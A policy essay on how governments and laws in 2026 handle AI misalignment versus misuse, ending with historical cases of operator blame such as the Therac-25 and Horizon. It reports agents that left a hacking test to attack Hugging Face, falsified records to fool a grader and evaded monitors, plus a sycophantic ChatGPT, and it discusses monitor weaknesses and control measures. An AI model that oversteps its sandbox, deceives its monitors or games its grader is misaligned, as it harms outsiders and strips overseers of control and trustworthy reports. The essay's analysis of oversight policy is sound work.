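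The British institute kept working on misalignment after the change, which does not fit that reading. Within six months it had published *Lessons from a Chimp*, its critique of research on scheming, and launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. In 2026 it measured how often leading models cheat in its tests. The government explicitly ruled out two subjects, bias and freedom of speech, so people who worry about discrimination by AI have more reason to feel displaced than people who worry about misalignment.

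The American case is harder to judge. CSIS wants CAISI to develop standard templates for classifying and reporting misaligned behaviour, which would be a sensible job for it. The number of staff each institute assigned to misalignment before and after it was renamed would be far better evidence than the name.

### A spying campaign and a runaway test

Misuse does not always take priority in policy. The GTG-1002 spying campaign was misuse, yet it drew no stronger a response than the Hugging Face intrusion, in which nobody had told the agents to attack. According to *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, Washington's strongest response to GTG-1002 was one congressional hearing, which also covered quantum and cloud computing. The month after Anthropic disclosed the campaign, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Congress passed a defence bill with provisions on military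 and intelligence use of AI, and a House subcommittee advanced more than a dozen bills on online harm to children, some of them about chatbots.

The intrusion got a faster and wider response. On 3 August the leaders of a House cybersecurity subcommittee called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a briefing. The same day, fifteen Republican state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve all its data on the incident. By mid-September senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Other Senate negotiators wanted to give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

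The forum participant had expected officials to shrug off a model that merely misbehaved, and they clearly did not shrug off the intrusion. But the agents had also used previously unknown flaws to break into a real company, and the participant had expected that sort of hacking ability to alarm officials. We therefore can't tell from the intrusion whether officials were reacting to misalignment or to capability.

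The two events also differed in how the public heard about them. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that the July intrusion made an impression partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. In April, Anthropic had disclosed in a 244-page document that Claude Mythos Preview broke out of a test environment and posted on public websites without being asked to, but few people noticed the disclosure. The attack on Mexican government agencies was large-scale misuse, but Anthropic never gave it a prominent report of its own, and it also got little attention.

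Misuse has also prompted drastic action. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that took Anthropic's two most powerful models offline, because officials thought their safeguards against catastrophic cyberattacks were too weak. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, objected that the government had to improvise with a trade law and had no options between doing nothing and "a shutdown felt around the world". Officials have thus responded forcefully to some cases of both misuse and AI acting unasked, and ignored other cases of each.

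A rule against misuse hindered Hugging Face's defense during the intrusion. Platformer reports that the Trump administration had made American companies limit their public models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. Hugging Face therefore couldn't use the best American models to defend itself and turned to Chinese ones. This is a drawback of concentrating on misuse, because a restriction meant for criminals hampered a company under attack from another company's agents.

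Some of the responses also treated the intrusion as an ordinary security problem. Nvidia organised an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open cyberdefence tools, which could protect the next target but would not make agents less inclined to attack. The attorneys general complained that OpenAI lacked "reasonable controls or oversight", and the House subcommittee asked how carefully it secured and monitored its tests. These are fair concerns about the company, but they do not address why the agents knowingly exceeded their instructions. The data OpenAI has to preserve could help to answer that question too.

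### What the bills would cover

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is mainly about AI systems acting unasked. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote it for companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large models. The companies would have to be able to suspend or shut down those models, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". There are four kinds of covered incident:

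- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- a model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions.

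The bill deals with misuse mostly in passing, by requiring companies to be able to cut off accounts that pose a risk of lawbreaking.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in the House in July, is broader. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps someone develop or release a weapon, carries out an attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Companies would also have to report "critical safety incidents", which include theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety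 incident require no actual harm.

The table applies the two definitions to five events.

| Event | Covered incident under the AI Kill Switch Act? | Critical safety incident under the FRONTIER Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist kills 60 people with a bioweapon that a model helped to design | Arguably, since the developer did not intend it | Yes, if the help was not publicly available |
| Spies steal a model's weights | No | Yes |
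| Spies use a model to break into 30 organisations | Probably not | Only if the deaths, injuries or damage are large enough |
| In ordinary use, a model hides its actions from its developer's monitors | Yes | Only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| Agents leave a hacking test and attack another company | Unclear | Probably, as loss of control |

The last row is awkward for Lieu and Moran. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face intrusion. But the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test, so the company could claim the exemption. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

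A shutdown requirement would not have helped much in July, because OpenAI could turn its models off but did not know they were attacking anyone.

The FRONTIER Act has a narrower exemption, for deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill also applies to models that a company uses only internally, like the main one in the July attack. The bill's weakness is that its definitions do not include "loss of control", so companies and officials could argue about what must be reported.

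Two more bills appeared late in the year. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. CAISI could also require companies to keep a set level of human oversight and limit how fast their models' capabilities grew. If the bill passed, CAISI, which the government had directed towards misuse in 2025, would gain wide powers over misalignment.

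Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Depending on the tests, this could catch both misuse and misalignment. But the requirement would not by itself have prevented the July attack, because the main model was still in testing.

### What the dates can and cannot show

The intrusion does not explain all of these bills, since two of them originated before it became public. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the break-in and eight days before OpenAI admitted its part. The headline of Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) is misleading, because the agents had already been in Hugging Face's systems for two days by 13 July.

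The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft that Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June (described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July text is dated the day after OpenAI's disclosure, and it cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. The intrusion may have contributed to that change, but a new draft might have had a shorter deadline anyway. Scott Alexander also warned in July, in *The Hugging Face Incident*, that it might be too soon to credit the incident for the good news from Washington.

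The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act became public four months or more after the disclosures, and their sponsors mention runaway agents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs' complaint that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents". But politicians tend to cite what is in the news, and they had other reasons to act that autumn, including a sharp rise in cyberattacks that used AI. Schiff had also been consulting experts on AI for four years.

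The dates are more useful as evidence against crowding out. Despite years of attention to deepfakes, fraud and bioweapons, two members of Congress from different parties drafted a bill mainly about AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, and they did so before the public had heard of the intrusion.

There are also weaker signs of spillover. When Lieu and Moran announced their bill, they cited both OpenAI's runaway agents and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's models as reasons for it. The FRONTIER Act puts help with weapons and evasion of control in the same definition, so a legislator who votes for it out of fear of terrorists also votes for rules on misalignment. Nobody can say how much attention to one danger increased support for rules on the other without knowing what each supporter would have done if only one had been in the news.

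Crowding out could still happen later, when bills compete for votes. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. In early December all four bills discussed here were still proposals. Negotiators may have to drop some provisions to get a bill passed, and a rule about bioweapons is easier to defend than one about "loss of control", which companies can call vague. If the first of these bills to become law keeps its provisions on weapons and stolen weights but loses those on deception and evading control, that will be much better evidence of crowding out than anything so far.

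## Which safeguards against misuse and accidents also work against misalignment

If defences against criminals also stop misaligned AI, it matters much less which danger leads governments to pay for them. Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think the main defence against misalignment, as against misuse, should lie outside the model, in better cybersecurity and infrastructure that is hard to attack.

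A hospital that fixes the flaws in its software becomes harder to break into, both for a criminal gang and for an AI agent that nobody told to attack. In July 2026 Hugging Face shut out its attackers before it knew that they were OpenAI's agents. The security company Recorded Future points out in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered had failed. But the agents needed only a few successes, and they had copied private code by the time Hugging Face stopped them.

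Hardening systems also works against misaligned AI because it limits what any intruder can do. Safeguards that work by finding a person with bad intentions are much less useful when there is no such person.

| Safeguard | Expected source of the threat | Does it work if the threat is the AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | A criminal who wants access | Hardly at all, since the developer has access first |
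| Refusal training | A user who makes a harmful request | Unreliably, because it depends on the model's own tendencies |
| Usage monitoring | Customers | Yes, if the company also watches its own agents and protects its records from them |
| Security of model weights | Thieves, spies and dishonest staff | It can stop a model from copying itself elsewhere, but not from doing harm where it is |
| Limited permissions | Anyone who gains control of an account | Yes, as long as the software enforcing the limits is sound |
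| Incident reporting | Events that cause visible harm | Only if the rules cover disobedience that has not yet hurt anyone |
| Outside investigation | A fault that leaves evidence | Yes, if investigators can study the model and its training |

### Screening and refusals

Customer screening would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI was running the agents itself, and the main model had no customers.

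Refusal training is harder to judge. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "extremely brittle" against misuse, mainly because a fraudster's request often looks just like a marketer's. An agent that acts unasked usually has more information about what it is doing, so training it to hold back could work better against misalignment than against misuse. Some of the July agents refused to take part, but most of those on the message board joined in. Refusal also depends on the model's own values, which are in doubt when the concern is misalignment.

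Suppose a model refuses 90% of criminal requests and a monitor catches 90% of the rest. A criminal then succeeds once in 100 attempts. If the model starts the harmful act itself, there is no request to refuse and only the monitor can stop it, so the model succeeds once in 10 attempts. A company that tested its safeguards only against criminals would underestimate the danger from its own agents by a factor of ten.

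### Monitoring, locks and permissions

Monitoring transfers well in principle because, as Ngo pointed out, companies can monitor both customers and models with much the same tools. OpenAI already had such monitors in July but had not run them on its hacking tests. However, an agent working inside a company may be able to reach records that no customer could. In October 2026 METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as security-critical infrastructure. The same month, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had also revealed several.

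Companies secure model weights so that nobody can steal a model and run it without safeguards. The same security would make it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers. It would not have protected Hugging Face, because the agents could attack it while OpenAI still had full possession of the models.

Limited permissions carry over best to misalignment, because they restrict an agent whatever its reason for overstepping. A token that could only manage web addresses would have saved PocketOS's data whether its agent was confused or wilful. A companion report to Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access it needs, first among ten principles for managing agents. Recorded Future recommends treating refusals as one layer of protection and ensuring that network barriers, separate credentials and approval for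 important actions still work when a model misbehaves. The July agents also had limited permissions, but they found flaws in the software meant to enforce those limits. More capable agents will presumably find more flaws, so the software will need constant repair.

Some defences against misuse could make misalignment more dangerous. Access to users' personal information could help a model recognise criminals, but it would also give a misbehaving model more to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose such access because it violates the principle of least privilege. They support releasing powerful models openly, partly so that defenders can use them to find weaknesses before attackers do. They concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and propose proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

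Their claim therefore holds for hardened infrastructure and for most measures that restrict what an agent can access, but not for everything governments and companies do about misuse.

### What companies must report

A government cannot respond to an incident it never hears about. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

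- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in much the same way as the FRONTIER Act
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without companies' names. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation. It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

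Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The law's provision on deception requires no injury, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm. The article also says the law excludes the sort of test OpenAI was running, but the exception covers only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

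METR's investigators later found that some agents had falsified records to fool the automated grader. Lawyers could dispute whether a grader counts as one of the developer's "controls or monitoring", and whether these small falsifications showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's conclusion is defensible, but the fact that the attack happened during a test is a poor reason for it.

SB 53 addresses misalignment better before an incident than after one. Large developers must publish a framework that covers, among other things, the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

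New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline. The version the legislature first passed would have counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious damage and violations of fundamental rights. Hoffmann describes the EU's code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act.

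| Law | Deadline for the first report | Does it cover disobedience without physical harm? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Only deception that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably on much the same terms as in California |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Without undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | Sometimes, since the code gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights |

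A break-in like July's could count as a serious incident under the European rules even though it injured nobody. But the Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack.

The July attack shows why it matters what starts the reporting deadline. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged the agents on 27 June. If the law had required unauthorised behaviour to be reported within 15 days, the report would have been due on 12 July, a day after the agents began running commands on Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June. Even the 15-day deadline would have fallen a month before the attack if it had run from the first warning signs on 26 May.

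However, legislators cannot require companies to report all disobedience, because leading models try to cheat in tests so often that trivial reports would overwhelm the emergency office. OpenAI has proposed a narrower trigger for reporting. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wants SB 53 to apply to models still in training or evaluation, and to cover conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information. This would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the message board that made it possible. It might be better to require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary that its developer set up to contain it, even if the agent harms nobody outside the company.

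California and Congress may soon change the rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would cover dangerous capabilities and security breaches as well as safety incidents.

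### Databases built on news

Public databases fill some of the gap left by confidential reports. Hoffmann reported in October 2025 that the AI Incident Database had collected more than 1,200 incidents since November 2020. But because the database relies on journalism, it will seldom include cases where an agent quietly ignores an instruction inside a company.

The OECD's incident monitor also works from news articles, and an AI model writes its summaries. One entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), says that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped controlled environments. But Anthropic's agents had been accidentally connected to the internet, so they had not escaped. A researcher who counted escapes from such summaries would mistake a setup error for evidence about what the agents tend to do.

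METR's list of 44 incidents avoids some of these problems because it does not rely on the news. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm but did not. This definition would be especially useful for misalignment, because an agent that fails to get past a barrier may have the same tendency as one that succeeds.

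Even a complete list of incidents would not explain what caused them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* sorts causes into three groups: the system itself, such as its training data; its surroundings, such as an instruction planted by an attacker; and its handling of the task, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools the agent used, and news reports rarely contain any of these.

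### Independent investigations

The remedy also depends on why a model misbehaved. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action does not by itself prove misalignment. If the model broke a rule by mistake, a simple filter may be enough to prevent a repeat, but a model that was deliberately subverting the rule will find a way around the filter, and the developer will need a stronger and more expensive remedy.

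On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, METR proposed a way to investigate AI incidents. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would log incidents systematically, and independent researchers would lead or thoroughly review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fix would remove the cause. They would need to interview staff, run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests releasing basic facts sooner.

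This is the only one of the seven safeguards in the table designed to discover what a model tends to do and why. The others mostly catch or contain bad behaviour. The main weakness of this safeguard is that companies decide who gets access and what they can study.

The investigation of the July attack met only part of METR's standard. Redwood Research said OpenAI set "an excellent precedent" by providing the agents' unedited reasoning. But the researchers could not rerun the main model, and they had agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. One critic of these terms wanted companies to give investigators the sort of access American air-crash investigators have, and wanted the law to require it after serious incidents. Requiring this access seems right, at least for attacks on outsiders, because the company with the evidence also has the most to lose from it. The law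 could also require a company to keep a secure copy of any model it shuts down, so that investigators could test it later.

### What the Morris worm left behind

An earlier accident led people to build defences that proved useful against criminals. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. He wanted to measure the network's size, but a bug made the program spread so fast that it overwhelmed about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) describes how administrators and researchers, mostly strangers to one another, worked out a defence overnight. At a meeting five days later, officials and researchers concluded that somebody needed to be in charge. Within about five weeks Carnegie Mellon University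 had the first Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT).

Morris's worm was an accident, but the response teams set up after it also had to deal with deliberate attacks, such as the Melissa virus in 1999. Much of their work is the same either way, because they can disconnect a machine or warn other networks without knowing anybody's motive. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. A similar team for AI agents might have helped in July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer two days before starting the investigation that traced the attack to its own agents. If both companies had been sending details of unusual traffic to the same team, somebody might have linked the attack to OpenAI's agents sooner.

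However, CERT began with four part-time workers, some of whom had no background in security. The Foundation for American Innovation cites research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who found that the hardest part of building a wider network was getting people to trust one another. That took about 15 years, and when Melissa struck, more than a decade after the worm, much of the world still had no team. AI companies may find it even harder to trust one another, since they compete and an incident report can show rivals how a company trains its models. Agents improved a great deal between early 2026 and July, so a network that wasn't ready until 2041 would come far too late.

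The foundation prefers building such a network to banning whole categories of experiment. This is reasonable for accidents like the worm, which people could clean up within days. Yudkowsky and Soares would object that nobody can clean up after a superintelligence, and emergency response does not address that fear.

CERT is also a poor model for harm that involves no intrusion. Hoffmann concludes from the AI Incident Database that no single approach can prevent every kind of harm. Security can reduce misuse and attacks but does not help when a working system is used in the wrong setting, and better testing will not make a careless supervisor pay attention. Misalignment is similarly varied. When ChatGPT began flattering its users in April 2025, it used only the access OpenAI had given it, so an emergency team would have found no intruder to shut out. OpenAI had to bring back the older model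 and reconsider what it was rewarding in training.

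## When blaming the operator hid a design fault, and when it did not

The dispute over whether PocketOS's founder or its vendors were to blame for its lost data resembles arguments about other machines going back at least eighty years. Blaming the user sometimes delayed the discovery of a fault in the machine by months or decades, but in other cases the user had made the mistake.

### Wheels, flaps and "pilot error"

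During the Second World War, American crews of B-17 and B-25 bombers and P-47 fighters often landed safely and then retracted the wheels, dropping the plane onto its belly. They had meant to retract the flaps, the hinged parts of the wing that help a plane fly slowly. Accident reports increasingly used the term "pilot error".

In 1943 the army asked Alphonse Chapanis, the only psychologist at its Wright Field research base in Ohio, to explain the mistake. According to *The Adolescence of Engineering Psychology* (Roscoe, 1997), Chapanis immediately noticed that the wheel and flap controls were side by side and nearly identical. In the C-47 transport plane, the two controls were apart and worked differently, and its crews never made the mistake. This is strong evidence against carelessness as the cause. If careless C-47 crews would have made five such mistakes on average over the same period,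 the chance of seeing none would be less than 1%.

The army attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to the wheel control and a wedge to the flap control. Roscoe writes that crews of the modified planes stopped making the mistake, but he was writing some fifty years later and largely from memory, so the mistake may not have stopped quite so completely.

Chapanis found the design fault quickly once he was asked to look, but the habit of blaming pilots lasted longer. In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones, psychologists at the same base, studied 460 errors pilots had made with controls. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, quotes their description of how the military divided responsibility. Engineers dealt with mechanical failures, and the people in charge of selection and training dealt with pilots' errors. A report of "pilot error" therefore went to people who could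 not change the cockpit.

In a companion study, *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display*, Fitts and Jones (1947) collected 270 anonymous accounts of misread instruments. Thirty-six of them involved misreading the altimeter by 1,000 feet. Pilots at every level of experience made the errors, which is hard to explain if the cause was poor training.

Fitts (1947), in *Psychological Research on Equipment Design*, describes a B-29 bomber's flight engineer, who sat facing backwards. The engine on his right had its control on his left. When that engine developed trouble over the Atlantic, he hurriedly shut down a healthy one on the other side. Fitts concluded that minor design changes often did more good than months of intensive training.

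Fitts and Jones collected stories and did not count flights, so they could not say how often such errors happened. They also had no stories from pilots who had died in crashes. A newspaper covered what appears to be the same research under the headline *Show Pilot Error Causes Most Air Crashes*, although it also reported that in half of the errors the pilot had operated the wrong control.

### The Therac-25 and the impossible overdose

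The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with either electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the eleven machines in use in the United States and Canada gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, between June 1985 and January 1987. A normal dose was about 200 rads, but the first victim received an estimated 15,000 to 20,000.

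When that patient told the technician in Marietta, Georgia, that the machine had burned her, the technician said this was impossible. Her cancer doctor at first attributed the redness to her disease or to a normal reaction. In Yakima, Washington, hospital staff investigating a striped burn X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), wrote to them in February 1986 that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused the injury. It added that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it had investigated an overdose in Ontario the previous summer.

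The Therac-25 is only a loose example of operator blame, because AECL did not accuse the operators. But its confidence in the machine left doctors and hospitals looking for causes in the patients and their surroundings, which delayed discovery of the design fault much as blaming the operators would have.

The breakthrough came in Tyler, Texas, where the same operator had treated two patients who received overdoses three weeks apart. Both times she had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with her to repeat what she had done, and they found that the overdose happened only if she made the correction quickly.

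The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and during most of that time its software did not register changes. If an operator corrected the treatment from X-rays to electrons during that period, one part of the machine would switch to electrons while another kept the settings for X-rays, which require a much stronger beam. An experienced operator could easily finish a correction within eight seconds. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager told him he had to type faster.

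In April 1986, ten months after the first overdose, AECL told hospitals to remove the cap from the key that operators used for corrections and tape over the switch. But in January 1987 a second patient in Yakima received an overdose because of a different bug. The software skipped a safety check whenever a counter was at zero, and the counter returned to zero on every 256th pass.

The deeper fault was that AECL had relied on software for protections that earlier machines had in hardware. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same bug as the one in Tyler, but separate circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, the bug only blew fuses, sometimes three times a week, whenever new students arrived and made unusual corrections. In February 1987, twenty months after the first overdose, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called for hospitals to stop using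 the Therac-25 for routine treatment until AECL had made hardware changes as well.

### Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor indicated that the plane's nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. After the crash, the company stressed that an existing emergency procedure covered the problem and that another crew had landed the same plane safely the day before. That crew had help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

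MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the plane had two, and it could activate again after the pilots had counteracted it. Flight recorder data showed this behaviour within weeks, and Boeing began changing the software. But airlines kept flying the plane on the assumption that pilots who knew the procedure would cope. In December 2018 the US aviation regulator estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

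On 10 March 2019, four and a half months after the Lion Air crash, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Satellite data showed that its path resembled the Lion Air plane's, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days.

Boeing's chief executive still said in April that the pilots had not completely followed the procedure. Indonesia's investigators found mistakes by the crew and maintenance staff as well as faults in the design. But Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. A US House committee found in 2020 that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, so blaming an airline pilot for the same delay explains very little.

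### Horizon's missing money

In 1999, the British Post Office began introducing Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as independent business people, usually had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office accused many of them of theft or false accounting. BCS (2025), the professional body for computing in Britain, reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions between 1999 and 2015. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* gives about 1,000.

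Wyn Williams, the retired judge who led the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, concluded in the *Introduction* to its 2025 report that software errors had produced illusory gains as well as losses. Theft can explain missing money but not a surplus. Williams also found that some Fujitsu and Post Office employees knew about the errors. According to Payne (2025), the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" when it prosecuted people.

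The law made this fiction hard to challenge, because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. Many subpostmasters testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon, much as AECL had reassured hospitals.

Blame shifted from the subpostmasters to the Horizon software after more than 500 of them sued together and obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. The High Court ruled on Horizon's reliability on 16 December 2019 (ObiterJ, 2025), two decades after the software was introduced. In 2024, Parliament passed a law quashing convictions. By then some subpostmasters had been to prison, and some had died before receiving compensation, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read*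 (2025). Nigel Railton, the chair of the Post Office, admitted that it "did not listen to postmasters" (Post Office, 2025).

### When the driver was at fault

Famous reversals like these do not show how often blaming users is wrong, because an inquiry that correctly blames the user seldom attracts a book or a television series. Two disputes about cars are a useful check.

Before 1966, American carmakers and the safety groups they supported encouraged the public to blame crashes on "the nut behind the wheel". Critics such as Ralph Nader, in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), pointed out that rigid steering columns and hard dashboards were killing people in crashes they could have survived. In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars. This history gave people reason to be sceptical two decades later, when Audi blamed its customers for accidents.

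Hundreds of Audi 5000 owners reported that their cars had shot forwards or backwards when they put them into gear, even though they were pressing the brake. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* showed an Audi apparently accelerating by itself, without telling viewers that an expert had rigged the car with compressed air.

By 1989, government researchers in the United States, Canada and Japan had all concluded that most of the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The brakes were strong enough to hold the cars against the engine, so a driver's account could be true only if the engine and brakes had failed at the same moment, then worked normally again without leaving a trace. Pressing the wrong pedal explained both the acceleration and the apparent brake failure.

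The design still mattered. The American researchers thought the pedal layout, and brief surges in some idling engines, might have made the mistake more likely. Audi added a lock that kept the car in park until the driver pressed the brake, and reports of sudden acceleration fell. The lock was the same sort of remedy as Chapanis's rubber wheel. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989), a follow-up to the wartime research, found that people made very similar control errors in cars and on computers.

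Toyota's case is less clear. After a crash near San Diego killed four people in August 2009, Toyota recalled millions of cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal itself could stick. Many people suspected that the electronic throttle was faulty too. US regulators examined data recorders from 58 cars whose drivers had reported sudden acceleration, and 35 of the recorders showed no braking. They also asked NASA to study the electronics, including more than 280,000 lines of code. In February 2011 they announced that NASA had found no electronic fault that could explain the dangerous accelerations. NASA added that this did not prove there wasn't one.

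In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a 2007 crash that killed one woman and injured another. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had spent more than a year studying the code. He testified that corrupted memory could stop part of the software and leave the throttle open. Tests in which engineers deliberately caused this failure supported him, but nobody showed that the failure had happened in the crash.

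The jury and NASA could both have been largely right. A rare software fault might have caused one crash even if nearly all the others happened because drivers pressed the wrong pedal or a pedal got trapped. The jury also had to decide only what was more likely than not in a single case. Even if the electronics were sound, Toyota was still at fault for misleading the public about the floor mats and sticking pedals, for which it agreed in 2014 to pay $1.2 billion.

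### What made a verdict reliable

| Case | Did unconnected users report the same thing? | Most useful evidence | Who reached the later verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wartime aircraft | Yes, in at least three types of plane | The C-47, whose crews did not make the mistake | Army psychologists |
| Therac-25 | Yes, at four hospitals and clinics | Hager's reproduction of the fault | Hospital staff, then the FDA |
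| 737 MAX | Yes, the crews of two airlines had the same trouble | Flight recorders and satellite data | Investigators and regulators in several countries |
| Horizon | Yes, at hundreds of branches | Fujitsu's records of known errors | The High Court |
| Audi 5000 | Yes, hundreds of drivers | Tests of the brakes and engine | Three governments |
| Toyota | Yes, thousands of drivers | Crash recorders and the software code | Regulators and NASA; one jury disagreed |

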